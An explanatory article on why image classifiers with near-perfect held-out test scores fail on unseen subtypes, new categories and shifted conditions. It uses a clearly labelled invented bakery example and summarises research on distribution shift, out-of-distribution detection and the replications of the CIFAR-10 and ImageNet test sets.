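# Why image recognition with a high test score fails on people, objects and settings missing from its data

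## What a test score measures

Image classification is the task of giving a photograph one label from a list, such as "cat" or "dog", "melanoma" or "harmless mole", "plain croissant" or "cheese Danish". Most programs that do this today are neural networks, which learn from photographs that people have already labelled. Developers judge a finished classifier chiefly by its accuracy on labelled photographs that they kept out of training. This test score can come close to 100%, but classifiers with such scores have failed on people, objects and places missing from their data.

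### Training and the held-out test

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through layers of arithmetic whose adjustable settings, called weights, start out random. The last layer produces one number for each possible label, and a final step turns these into probabilities that add up to 100%. The network's output is the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. During training, a program checks the probability of the label a person chose for the photograph. It computes a penalty that is larger when this probability is lower, then shifts every weight slightly to lower the penalty. It repeats this across the whole collection, often dozens of times.

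A network can do well on its training photographs by learning patterns that also hold for other photographs, such as the layered crescent of a croissant, or by memorising the answer for each photograph. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, compares two students who prepare for an exam with past papers. One memorises every answer. The other has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns, and gets 90% right. If the exam reuses old questions, the first student scores 100%. If the questions are new, the second may still score 90%, while the first can't answer any.

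In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that a network can memorise an entire training set. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and gave every training photograph a random label, so that nothing in the pictures predicted the labels. An Inception network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set. On test images it scored 9.78%, about what blind guessing among ten labels would give. The same network, trained in the same way on the true labels, scored 85.75% on test images. Training accuracy was 100% in both cases, so it could not be used to tell which network had learned to recognise objects in new photographs.

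A network's confidence does not indicate whether its answers on new images are right. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different random starting weights on one fixed set of random labels for CIFAR-10. As training went on, the networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, their accuracy stayed near chance while they grew more confident and disagreed more with one another.

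Developers test an image recognition model on photographs that were not used to train it. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, describes the usual procedure. The developer randomly divides the labelled photographs into a training set and a held-out test set, in a ratio of two to one, 80 to 20, or even 90 to 10 if the collection is large. The developer trains the model on the training set only, then runs it on the test set. The share of test photographs it labels correctly is its held-out accuracy.

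A random split can leave too few examples of a small category in one of the sets, so developers often split each category separately in the same proportion, as Raschka recommends. This is called stratification. Developers also usually try many versions of a model and keep the best. They set aside a third portion of the data, the validation set, for choosing among the versions, because using the test set to choose would make the chosen version's test score too high.

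A held-out test is good at exposing overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training photographs more closely than other photographs from the same source. The network trained on random labels is an extreme case, scoring 100% on the training set and 9.78% on the test set. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks, the held-out tests that research groups share to compare their models, as the dominant method of evaluation.

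### A bakery classifier

Real bakery scanners exist, but this example and its figures are invented. A bakery chain in one city wants a camera at the till that recognises its 20 kinds of pastry. Staff take and label 10,000 photographs. A random split puts 8,000 into the training set and 2,000 into the held-out test set. The model labels 1,980 of the 2,000 test photographs correctly, so its held-out accuracy is 99.0%. Guessing would give about 5%. Since the model wasn't trained on the test photographs, it must have learned much more than the labels of the 8,000 it was trained on.

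Another random draw of 2,000 photographs would have given a slightly different count. The textbook formula for a 95% interval puts a size on that variation:

0.99 ± 1.96 × √(0.99 × 0.01 / 2,000) = 0.99 ± 0.0044

For the bakery's 2,000 photographs, this formula gives a range of 98.6% to 99.4%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, tested several such formulas on text classifiers, where the arithmetic is the same, and found this one among the least accurate when samples are small or scores are near 100%. The Wilson interval, which did better in her simulations, gives 98.5% to 99.4% for the bakery, so the choice of formula hardly matters with 2,000 photographs. The uncertainty is far larger with few test cases. For a classifier of autism spectrum disorder with a reported accuracy of 95.0%, *Beyond Anatomy* (2026) calculates that 57 correct answers out of 60 would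 give a Wilson interval of about 86.3% to 98.3%.

The bakery's interval applies only to new photographs taken in the same way, in the same shops, with the same cameras and the same range of pastries. If the staff took a very large number of these, the model would label an estimated 98.6% to 99.4% of them correctly. The method used to calculate this range captures the true share about 95 times in 100. Course slides from mlfoundations (2021) treat similar performance on new data from the same source as the least one should expect of a classifier.

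A larger test set makes the accuracy estimate more precise but doesn't change what it measures. Doubling the precision takes four times as many test photographs, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* explains. With 8,000 photographs, the bakery's margin would shrink from about 0.4 to about 0.2 percentage points, but the estimate would still describe only one chain in one city. The formula doesn't account for the model's accuracy at another bakery's tills.

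Even the narrow reading depends on the test photographs being independent of one another and of the training set. If staff photographed each tray five times in a row, a random split would put near-identical pictures in both sets, and a model that had memorised the tray would be scored as if it had recognised the pastry. In a lecture at MIT in autumn 2024, Sara Beery warned that off-the-shelf tools split data at random by default, which she said gives developers "very falsely high expectations" when images share a place, a time or a context. Assigning whole trays or whole days to one set or the other would remove this flaw, but the test would still include only pastries that the chain bakes.

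### The shared-distribution assumption

Each source of photographs has a data distribution, which describes how often each kind of image appears with each label. The distribution is written P(x, y), where x is the image and y is its label, and it covers the lighting and the trays as well as the ratio of croissants to Danishes. The standard theory assumes that the photographs in training, testing and use come from the same distribution, each drawn independently of the rest. Textbooks abbreviate this as i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed".

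Under that assumption, the test score estimates the model's true error, which is the probability that it mislabels a new photograph from P. Because the model is fixed before the test begins, estimating this error is no harder than estimating an average. Without the assumption or a milder substitute, "we would be dead in the water," as Dive into Deep Learning puts it, because the score would support no conclusion about how the model performs in use.

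The random split satisfies only part of the assumption. It makes the training and test sets alike, because chance alone decides which photograph goes where, but it doesn't make either set resemble the place of use. Beery told her students that a match between training and use is "never true in the real world", since no dataset represents all of reality and the world keeps changing after the photographs are taken. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) asks whether a model with 99% accuracy on its test set would perform well in a real environment, and whether it learned the subsets of the data that the dataset's creators never thought about, such as different lighting.

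Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes that models sometimes keep working by luck after the distribution changes. But the developer no longer has grounds to expect 99.0% accuracy. Any drop in accuracy depends on what changed, and the developer can find its size only by measuring it.

### Four ways the assumption breaks

Any difference between the data distribution in training and the one in use is a distribution shift. For the bakery, four kinds matter.

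**Known kinds look different.** Suppose the chain opens a shop with yellow lamps and blue trays. The croissants are the same, but they look different in the images. This is covariate shift, which *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines in the usual way as a change in the distribution of images, P(x), while the probability of each label given the image, P(y|x), stays the same. A textbook example is a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons.

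**Known kinds change in frequency.** In December, mince pies rise from one sale in fifty to one in four. They look the same as in the training photographs, so the distribution of photographs within each kind, P(x|y), stays constant and only the frequency of each kind, P(y), changes. This is called label shift, and it can change overall accuracy, which is an average weighted by how often each kind occurs. Suppose the test set holds 100 photographs of each kind and all 20 of the model's errors are on mince pies. The model is then right on 80% of mince pies and 100% of everything else, so its overall accuracy falls as mince pies make up a larger share of sales.

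Every croissant in the training set is a crescent, but a newly acquired shop bakes them straight. The straight croissant is an unseen subtype, meaning a variety of a known category that is absent from the training data. The model may still classify it correctly, because "croissant" is one of the labels it can assign.

Formally, this is an extreme case of covariate shift. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) merged photographs of cats and dogs into a single "animal" class and produced covariate shift by changing the ratio of cats to dogs between training and test. If the training set had no cats at all, cats would be an unseen subtype of animal. The standard correction for covariate shift gives each training photograph a weight, equal to how common such images are in use divided by how common they are in training. *Dive into Deep Learning*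 notes that this weight becomes infinite when the training frequency is zero. The correction can't help a developer whose training data has no straight croissants, because there are no photographs of them to weight.

**An unseen category appears.** The chain adds a custard tart to its range. The training set has no images of it, and the model has no label for it. The bakery model is a closed-set classifier, which must choose a label from a fixed list, so it will mislabel the tart as one of the 20 older products, however high its confidence. Researchers often call this "semantic shift", and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the term for classes missing from training. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* uses it for a changed relationship between image and label, which most textbooks call concept shift. That would happen if the chain began selling its almond croissant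 under the name of another product. The training set would still have all the photographs it needs, but some labels would be out of date.

None of the four is overfitting. An overfitted bakery model would do worse on the 2,000 test photographs than on the 8,000 it trained on. The developer would see the gap and could add more photographs from the same shops or use a training method that discourages memorising. A model that scores 99.0% on both sets has no such gap, and the straight croissant and the custard tart are missing from both.

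### Edge cases and the long tail

Edge cases are inputs that occur in use but are rare or absent in the training data. Beery's example is a self-driving car behind a truck carrying a load of stop signs. At the bakery, an edge case might be a croissant with a bite taken out or two buns that fused in the oven.

Each of these is too rare to worry about on its own, but together they may not be rare. Suppose the bakery's shops produce 300 different oddities, and each turns up once in 10,000 photographs. Together they account for 3% of photographs, or about one customer in 33 if each customer buys a single pastry. Rare inputs like these are called the long tail because, on a chart that ranks kinds of input from most common to rarest, they form a long, low run to the right of a few tall bars.

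The chance that a given oddity is missing from 8,000 training photographs is (1 − 1/10,000)^8,000, or about 45%. So about 135 of the 300 would be missing from training, even though they occur in the same shops where the staff took the pictures. About 60 of the 2,000 held-out test photographs would show an oddity, so the tail counts towards the 99.0% in proportion to how common it is. But most of those oddities would appear only once, which is too few times to show how well the model does on any one of them. All 20 of the model's errors could be among those 60 photographs, in which case its accuracy on the tail would be about 67% and its overall score would still be 99.0%.

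Rare inputs can also be the ones that matter most. Beery mentioned that some studies of software that advises doctors on diagnoses find that it helps patients, while others find that doctors stop paying attention and miss important rare cases. The bakery's 300 oddities had a chance of entering the test set because its own shops produce them, but a pastry that only other bakeries make had no chance.

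## Why a test set from the same source cannot show what is missing

Suppose the chain buys a group of bakeries in another region and installs its classifier at their tills. Of the items these shops sell, 90% resemble the training photographs, and the model labels 99% of those correctly. Another 6% are unseen subtypes such as the straight croissant. The model gets 60% of them right, because some still look enough like the varieties in its training data. The remaining 4% belong to unseen categories such as the custard tart, and the model gets none of them right. Its accuracy in the new shops is the average of these three figures, weighted by how often each kind of item occurs:

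0.90 × 0.99 + 0.06 × 0.60 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.927

The model is right 92.7% of the time in the new shops, while its held-out accuracy is still 99.0%. In 10,000 sales, the errors fall as follows:

| Items sold | Number | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training photographs | 9,000 | 8,910 | 90 |
| Unseen subtypes | 600 | 360 | 240 |
| Unseen categories | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| All items | 10,000 | 9,270 | 730 |

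Based on the test score, the owner would expect about 100 errors in 10,000 sales. The model makes 730, and 640 of those are on new items, which make up a tenth of the sales.

Even 200,000 test photographs from the original shops, 100 times as many, wouldn't reveal this. They would only narrow the 95% interval to between 98.96% and 99.04%.

Straight croissants are missing from any such test set, so the model's answers to them don't affect the score. Two other models could give the same answers as the first on everything the original shops sell, while one labels every unseen subtype correctly and the other labels every one wrongly. All three would get the same score on any test set from the original shops, however large. In the new shops, the best would be right on 95.1% of items and the worst on 89.1%.

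### A label for every photograph

The 400 errors on unseen categories follow from the design of a closed-set classifier. Softmax turns the classifier's scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every result positive, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model has only three labels. It receives a photograph of a pastry that is on none of its lists, and its last layer gives scores of 6 for "croissant", 2 for "bun" and 1 for "doughnut". The probability of "croissant" is then

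e⁶ / (e⁶ + e² + e¹) = 403.4 / (403.4 + 7.4 + 2.7) = 0.976

The till displays "croissant" with a confidence of 97.6%. This figure shows how the label's score compares with the other two, not how well the photograph fits it. Scores of −4, −8 and −9 would give the same 97.6%, because softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. Even if all three scores were equal, giving each label 33.3%, the till would still display one of the three names.

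A model shown an unfamiliar pastry often does not give its labels nearly equal scores, so a developer cannot rely on low confidence as a warning. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model can be confident about a new category even though it has "no hope of reaching a correct label". In training, a network learns features that separate the labels on its list, and it need not learn any others. A model that separates cats from dogs may therefore label an aeroplane with high confidence if the aeroplane happens to have one of the features that distinguish the two animals.

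They showed this with a network trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. When they gave it photographs of dogs, its internal features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats, since its training had never required it to tell the two apart. A standard method that flags inputs with unusual features scored 0.537 at separating the dogs from the familiar categories, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

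Many image networks use a function called ReLU between their layers. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that the confidence of such networks approaches 100% as an input moves farther and farther from the training data in almost any direction.

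Their proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a straight-line function of the input. Multiplying all the numbers in an input by a larger and larger factor eventually moves it into a region that extends to infinity, where it stays. From then on each score changes at its own constant rate, so the gap between the highest score and the rest keeps growing. If the scores of 6, 2 and 1 double to 12, 4 and 2, the confidence rises from 97.6% to 99.96%. The theorem requires only the mild condition that no two labels have scores with identical slopes in the region.

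Real photographs can't be that far from the training data, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images. They also proved that an older design, the radial basis function network, gives nearly equal probabilities to all labels far from its training data. High confidence on such distant inputs therefore depends on the classifier's design.

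Later experiments with ordinary networks often showed the opposite tendency. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets, mostly of images. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions tended to drift towards a constant, close to the best answer possible without using the input. For a classifier, that answer is the frequency of each label in training. If the bakery model's training set had equal numbers of each of its 20 products, its predictions would drift towards 5% for each. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed settings determined most of the output. They also found exceptions, including images altered to fool the network, and couldn't say exactly when the tendency would hold.

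A custard tart has a pastry rim and a golden surface, like several of the chain's products, so it isn't far from the training data. Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns inputs that move away from that data without limit, and Kang and colleagues studied shifts in which a correct label still existed. Neither result covers the tart, so the bakery model might be very confident about it or quite unsure. In both cases the till displays one of 20 names, and none of them is correct.

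### Bounds on the loss of accuracy

Before anyone photographs the new shops, the owner may want to know how low accuracy could go. There is a simple answer if the owner knows how much the two data distributions differ. The total variation distance between distributions P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities that they assign to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(B) − Q(B)| over all events B

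One such event is that the model labels an item correctly, and the probability of this event is the model's accuracy. So a fixed model's accuracy can't differ between the two places by more than the total variation distance.

In the new shops, 90% of items come from the old distribution and 10% are new. Replacing a tenth of a distribution can't change the probability of any event by more than 0.10, so the total variation distance is at most 0.10 and accuracy can't fall from 99.0% to below 89.0%. Calculating directly from the mixture gives a slightly tighter range. The familiar items contribute 0.90 × 99.0, or 89.1 percentage points, and the new ones contribute between 0 and 10. Accuracy must therefore lie between 89.1% and 99.1%, a range that includes the example's 92.7%.

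The weak point of this calculation is the 10% share of new items, which the held-out test can't measure because it contains only the old distribution. If half of the items were new, the range would be 49.5% to 99.5%, too wide to guarantee much. The calculation also assumes that familiar items still look as they did in training, and yellow lamps in a shop would make that false for all of its stock.

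In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) looked for a bound that a developer could calculate. Their first theorem, for models that choose between two labels, uses a measure equal to twice the total variation distance, so its bound is looser than the one above. It would allow the bakery model an error of up to 21% even if both places agreed on what to call each item. They saw two drawbacks in using this measure. Nobody can estimate total variation accurately from a finite sample without knowing something about the distributions. The measure also counts every difference between the two places, including those that would not affect any model of the chosen type.

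Their second theorem replaces it with a narrower measure of difference. Leaving aside a term for sampling error, it has this form:

error in use ≤ error at the source + ½ d + λ

Two models of the chosen type may disagree more often on photographs from one place than on photographs from the other. The value d is twice the largest such difference across all pairs of models. Disagreement between models doesn't depend on the true labels, so a developer can estimate d from unlabelled photographs. Ben-David and colleagues showed that the developer can estimate a closely related measure by training a second classifier to tell the two places' photographs apart. The fewer mistakes this classifier makes, the larger that measure is.

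The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error at the source and error in use that any single model of that type could achieve. If λ is large, no model of that type does well in both places. One of their examples is a spam filter that moves from one group of email users to another. People mostly agree about what counts as spam, so one filter could serve both groups. λ is therefore small, and the bound can be informative.

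New categories set a minimum value for λ. Every version of the bakery model mislabels every item from an unseen category, so λ is at least 4% in the new shops. (The theorem is for two labels, but the main step of its proof works for any number.) The developer can't estimate λ from unlabelled photographs, because it depends on what the pastries really are, and someone has to look at them to find out. With unseen subtypes, λ may be close to zero, since a model that had learned both shapes could label both as croissants. But the developer would need labelled photographs of straight croissants to know that, and could then simply test the model on them.

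The sampling term is also a problem for neural networks because it grows with the VC dimension of the type of model, which is the largest number of inputs that such models can sort into two groups in every possible way. For a VC dimension of one million and 10,000 photographs from each place, the term comes to about 178. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound would be true but wouldn't rule out any error rate.

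### Testing at the new tills

Taking the test photographs from the new shops would reveal gaps as common as those in the example. A random sample of 2,000 items from the new tills would include about 120 items of unseen subtypes and 80 from unseen categories. The model would score about 92.7%, with a 95% interval of 91.6% to 93.8%, so the owner could see that the 99.0% score doesn't carry over. However, the people labeling the sample need to be able to write "none of these". If their form offers only the 20 old names, they will have to record the tarts as something else, and some of the model's errors will count as correct.

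Rare kinds are harder to catch. If a kind of pastry makes up one item in 10,000, the chance that a random sample of 2,000 misses it altogether is

(1 − 1/10,000)^2,000 = 0.82

So 82% of such samples contain no example of the pastry. The staff would need about 30,000 photographs for a 95% chance of including it at least once, and a single photograph can't show how often the model gets that pastry right. Collecting about 100 examples by random sampling would take a million photographs. Shops that sell 50,000 items a day would sell about five of these pastries a day.

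The overall score from the new shops accounts, on average, for rare kinds of pastry missing from the sample, because the rare kinds that do appear stand in for them. But the owner can't use the sample to measure the model's accuracy on one particular rare pastry. The owner may need to know that most if the pastry contains nuts and the model labels it as one that doesn't.

Statisticians can estimate how much a random sample has missed. In *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, McAllester and Schapire call the total probability of everything absent from a sample the "missing mass". The classical estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of kinds that appear exactly once divided by the sample size. If 60 kinds each appear once among the 2,000 items, the estimate is 60 / 2,000, or 3%, so about one item in 33 at these tills would be of a kind that the sample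 doesn't contain.

To see why the estimate works, suppose we remove one photograph from the sample of 2,000. The other 1,999 contain none of the same kind only if that kind appeared once in the sample. The share of photographs whose kind appears once is therefore the share that would have been new to a sample of 1,999. This is almost the same as the share of future photographs that will be new to a sample of 2,000.

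The 300 oddities from the original shops, each occurring once in 10,000 photographs, can be used to check this. On average, a random sample of 2,000 photographs would contain about 49 of them exactly once, which gives an estimate of 2.5%. It would miss about 246 of them, which together make up 2.5% of all items. Any single sample may differ from this average. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, calculated that the estimate's average squared error is at most about 0.62 divided by the sample size. For 2,000 photographs, that is a typical error of up to 1.8 percentage points, which is large beside an estimate of 3%.

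The estimate fails on a dataset collected category by category. Suppose the chain's staff had set out to take 500 photographs of each of the 20 products. No product would appear exactly once, so the estimate of the missing mass would be 0 / 10,000, or zero, whatever the shops sold. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the photographs, together with the next one from the till, are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order doesn't change their probability. A quota violates this assumption because the staff decide in advance which products to photograph, while the next photograph from the till depends on what a customer buys.

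New labels can undo a statistical guarantee even when the sample is properly random. Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible labels instead of a single one, and makes the set large enough to contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Xie and colleagues proved that this guarantee can fail if the method can output only labels that appear in its sample. In one of their examples, after 100 observations, the next item has an even chance of carrying a new label, so sets that should contain the true label 90% of the time can do so at most 50% of the time. In the bakery's new shops, even a set that always lists all 20 old labels can contain the true one at most 96% of the time.

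### Models with equal scores

Held-out accuracy can also mislead a developer choosing between models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. The term is an analogy with a set of equations that has more unknowns than equations. For example, x + y = 10 has many solutions and provides no basis for choosing one over another.

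At the bakery, one version of the model might recognise croissants by their crescent outline and another by their flaky layers. In the original shops every croissant has both, so the two versions score the same. The straight croissant has the layers but not the outline, so only the second version labels it correctly. The held-out test gives the developer no reason to prefer that version, and a slight change in how training starts could produce either.

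D'Amour and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs. They trained a common network, ResNet-50, 50 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. On the standard test images, the 50 models had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, 24 times as large. A model's score on the standard images did little to predict whether it would score above or below average on the pixelated ones.

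A larger model trained on far more data did better but still had the problem. D'Amour and colleagues adapted it to ImageNet 30 times, again changing only the random start. It averaged 86.2% on the standard images and 55.5% on the pixelated ones. On images with severely altered contrast it averaged 46.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points across the 30 versions, compared with 0.1 on the standard images.

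The starting weights explain only why the models differ from one another. The 50 smaller networks were all trained on the same data, and their average still fell by 56 points. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that some failures affect every model trained on a dataset. They cite a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. It could carry information from the doctor's examination that the rest of the photograph lacked, so the model with the best held-out accuracy would have to use it, whatever weights it started from.

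Pixelation changes how known objects look, so the ImageNet result is more relevant to new cameras than to new pastries. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a new camera. They trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, differing only in the random start of the last stage of training. The training photographs came from four types of camera. On a fifth type, the versions' accuracy varied more than it did on the standard test set. Two versions had almost identical confidence patterns on the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the fifth. A clinic that bought the fifth camera could not have told from the standard test which version it was getting.

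### Limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

The bakery's tills could avoid the forced answer if the model could decline to give one. Out-of-distribution detection is the attempt to build this ability. After training only on familiar photographs, the model must label familiar items and flag those from unseen categories. Experiments can measure how well existing detectors work, and mathematicians can also ask whether any method could come with a general guarantee. Fang, Li and colleagues studied this question in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and gave a fuller account in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

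Their definition of "learnable" requires a single method that, given enough training photographs, comes as close as desired to the best result its type of model can achieve. It must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data in a specified family, without knowing in advance which unfamiliar items will appear or how common they will be.

The first obstacle is overlap, which occurs when the same photograph could come from either a familiar or an unfamiliar category. Suppose a new ham-filled pastry looks identical from above to a plain croissant. Whether a model always labels this photograph "croissant" or always flags it as unfamiliar, it will be wrong about one of the two pastries. The best choice depends on how common the ham pastry is, and photographs of the old range contain no information about that. Fang and colleagues proved that detecting unfamiliar categories isn't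 learnable if three things hold: the familiar and unfamiliar data overlap, the type of model could handle either of them perfectly on its own, and the share of unfamiliar data could be anything. A family that includes every possible combination of data is certain to contain such cases, so no type of model that can draw the line between familiar and unfamiliar in more than one way can learn detection for that family.

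Fang and colleagues proved that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can still be impossible when no photograph could be both familiar and unfamiliar. Their result applies if, for every possible input, some version of the model would flag that input, if the VC dimension is finite, and if there is no limit to how many different inputs a version may accept as familiar. Neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension. This normally makes learning possible in ordinary classification, where training and use share one distribution. Here it is an obstacle, because unfamiliar items could lie in any gap between the training photographs, and a model of limited flexibility can't close every gap.

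Strictly speaking, this second result does not apply to digital photographs, because only a finite number of them are possible. But the number of possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 360,000 digits. Even in the finite case, Fang and colleagues showed that with a single familiar category, the type of model must be flexible enough to represent almost every possible way of sorting inputs into familiar and unfamiliar.

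Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection can be learned. If the method faces only a finite number of familiar distributions, success depends on whether a single model can be nearly the best on both the familiar data and every kind of unfamiliar data that might accompany it. This is plausible when unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. A bicycle on the bakery counter would qualify more easily than a custard tart. They concluded that nobody should expect one detection method to work everywhere.

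Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the earlier theory "highly pessimistic", given that detection works reasonably well in practice. Part of the pessimism comes from requiring uniform learnability, where the same number of training examples must be enough for every case. Non-uniform learnability lets that number vary, and they show that several of the negative results become positive under this weaker requirement. All of these theorems allow for a detector that reliably flags custard tarts, but the bakery would need photographs of custard tarts to find out whether it had one.

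## Experiments with new photographs of familiar categories

When the bakery chain took its classifier to another region, the new shops also sold new varieties and new products, so the owner couldn't tell from the total error count how much harm the change in photographs did by itself. Researchers can measure that effect by keeping a model and its list of labels unchanged and collecting new photographs of the same categories, so that every photograph has a correct answer on the list. If accuracy falls by more than sampling error can explain, either the new photographs are harder for the model or the old score was too high.

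### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The mildest version of the experiment repeats the procedure that produced the old test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). The dataset's makers had taken their pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails that search engines returned for about 75,000 nouns. They paid students to pick out suitable pictures, checked the students' choices and removed near-duplicates.

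Each CIFAR-10 category is a mixture of subtypes, so Recht and colleagues traced every picture back to its original search term. The most common term among the aeroplanes is "stealth bomber", so a new test set full of airliners would not have measured the same thing. They kept the 25 most common terms for each category, which together cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10. One researcher chose about 9,000 candidate pictures, following the instructions given to the students who labelled the original set, and a second removed any that looked unclear. They then drew about 2,000 of the remaining pictures, keeping the search terms in their original proportions. They ran no classifier on the pictures until the new set, now called CIFAR-10.1, was complete.

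A year later, the same group did the same for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). ImageNet's makers had searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each of 1,000 categories. Crowd workers then looked at grids of candidate pictures and marked the ones that showed the category. Recht and colleagues repeated the searches for pictures uploaded in about the same years and showed each candidate to at least ten workers. The share of workers who marked a picture is its selection frequency. They mixed pictures from the original test set into the grids to measure their selection frequencies too, then chose ten new pictures per category to match. The resulting 10,000 pictures form ImageNetV2.

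Every model they tested did worse on the new pictures. These are some of their results from 2019:

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10: random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet: ResNet, 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
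| ImageNet: AlexNet, a network from 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

On a chart of new scores against old ones, the models lie close to a straight line. For CIFAR-10 the line is

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

and for ImageNet it is

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The slope of 1.7 means that a model one point ahead of another on the old CIFAR-10 test was about 1.7 points ahead on the new one. On ImageNet, a one-point lead grew to about 1.1 points. Better models therefore lost fewer points of accuracy. But the best CIFAR-10 model's error rate almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the random-features model's error rate did not quite double.

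### Had researchers worn out the old test sets?

Research groups had tuned their models against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test pictures for almost ten years. They may have fitted the quirks of those pictures without noticing, which would have inflated their scores.

Recht and colleagues argued that if tuning to quirks of the old test set had caused the drops, the newest models, which had been tuned the most, would have lost some of their lead on new pictures. The slope of new scores against old scores would then have been below 1. Both slopes were above 1, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Chance could not explain the drops either, because the margin of error with 10,000 pictures is at most about one percentage point. When the group re-tuned models in the 2018 study, the models recovered only about 0.6 points.

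The argument doesn't exclude every effect of re-use. If tuning had raised all the scores by the same amount, they would all fall equally on the new test and the slope would not change. Recht and colleagues acknowledged this and said that testing for it would probably require a second test set drawn at random from the original collection, but neither dataset has one.

The researchers thought the new photographs were slightly harder. To test this, they built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from one pool of Flickr pictures, all with correct labels. On the version with matched selection frequencies, average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original score. On a version limited to pictures that at least 70% of workers had marked, it was 3.2 points below. On a version made of the ten most frequently marked pictures in each category, it was 2.1 points above. The choice of filter changed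 the score by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the lowest and highest scores among all the convolutional networks they tested, which ranged from AlexNet's successors to the best of 2018.

### The selection-bias reply

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in matching new pictures to old ones by selection frequency, because a frequency based on only ten workers is noisy. If 60% of all workers would mark a picture, eight or more out of ten will still mark it about 17% of the time by luck. The raw Flickr pool contains many such pictures, so a good share of its pictures with eight votes got them by luck. The original ImageNet pictures had already passed one filter, so eight votes for one of them are less likely to be luck. Matching by votes therefore pairs the old pictures with new ones that are, on average, slightly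 less clear.

Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets of pictures to new workers, 40 per picture. Recht and colleagues had measured average selection frequencies of 71% for the old pictures and 73% for the new. The new measurements were 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new, which put the new pictures 4.5 points behind instead of two points ahead. Engstrom and colleagues also used the original votes to repeat the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten. The loss of accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise in the votes was causing part of it.

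Next they estimated how the models would have scored if the new pictures had been as clear as the old. Reweighting the pictures by the new votes cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes are still noisy, so they used a statistical model to correct for the remaining noise, which reduced the drop to 3.6 points (±1.5). The slope also fell, from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09).

In the ImageNet experiment, the models' accuracy fell by about 12 points on correctly labelled photographs. After the correction, about 8 of those points come from a larger share of pictures that people also find less clear. The other 3.6 points cover all other causes, including any inflation from re-use, and Engstrom and colleagues thought that differences in strictness between workers might explain some of these too. A slope of 1 still gives no sign that the newest models' gains were illusory, but it is weaker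 evidence against inflation from re-use than a slope clearly above 1 would be.

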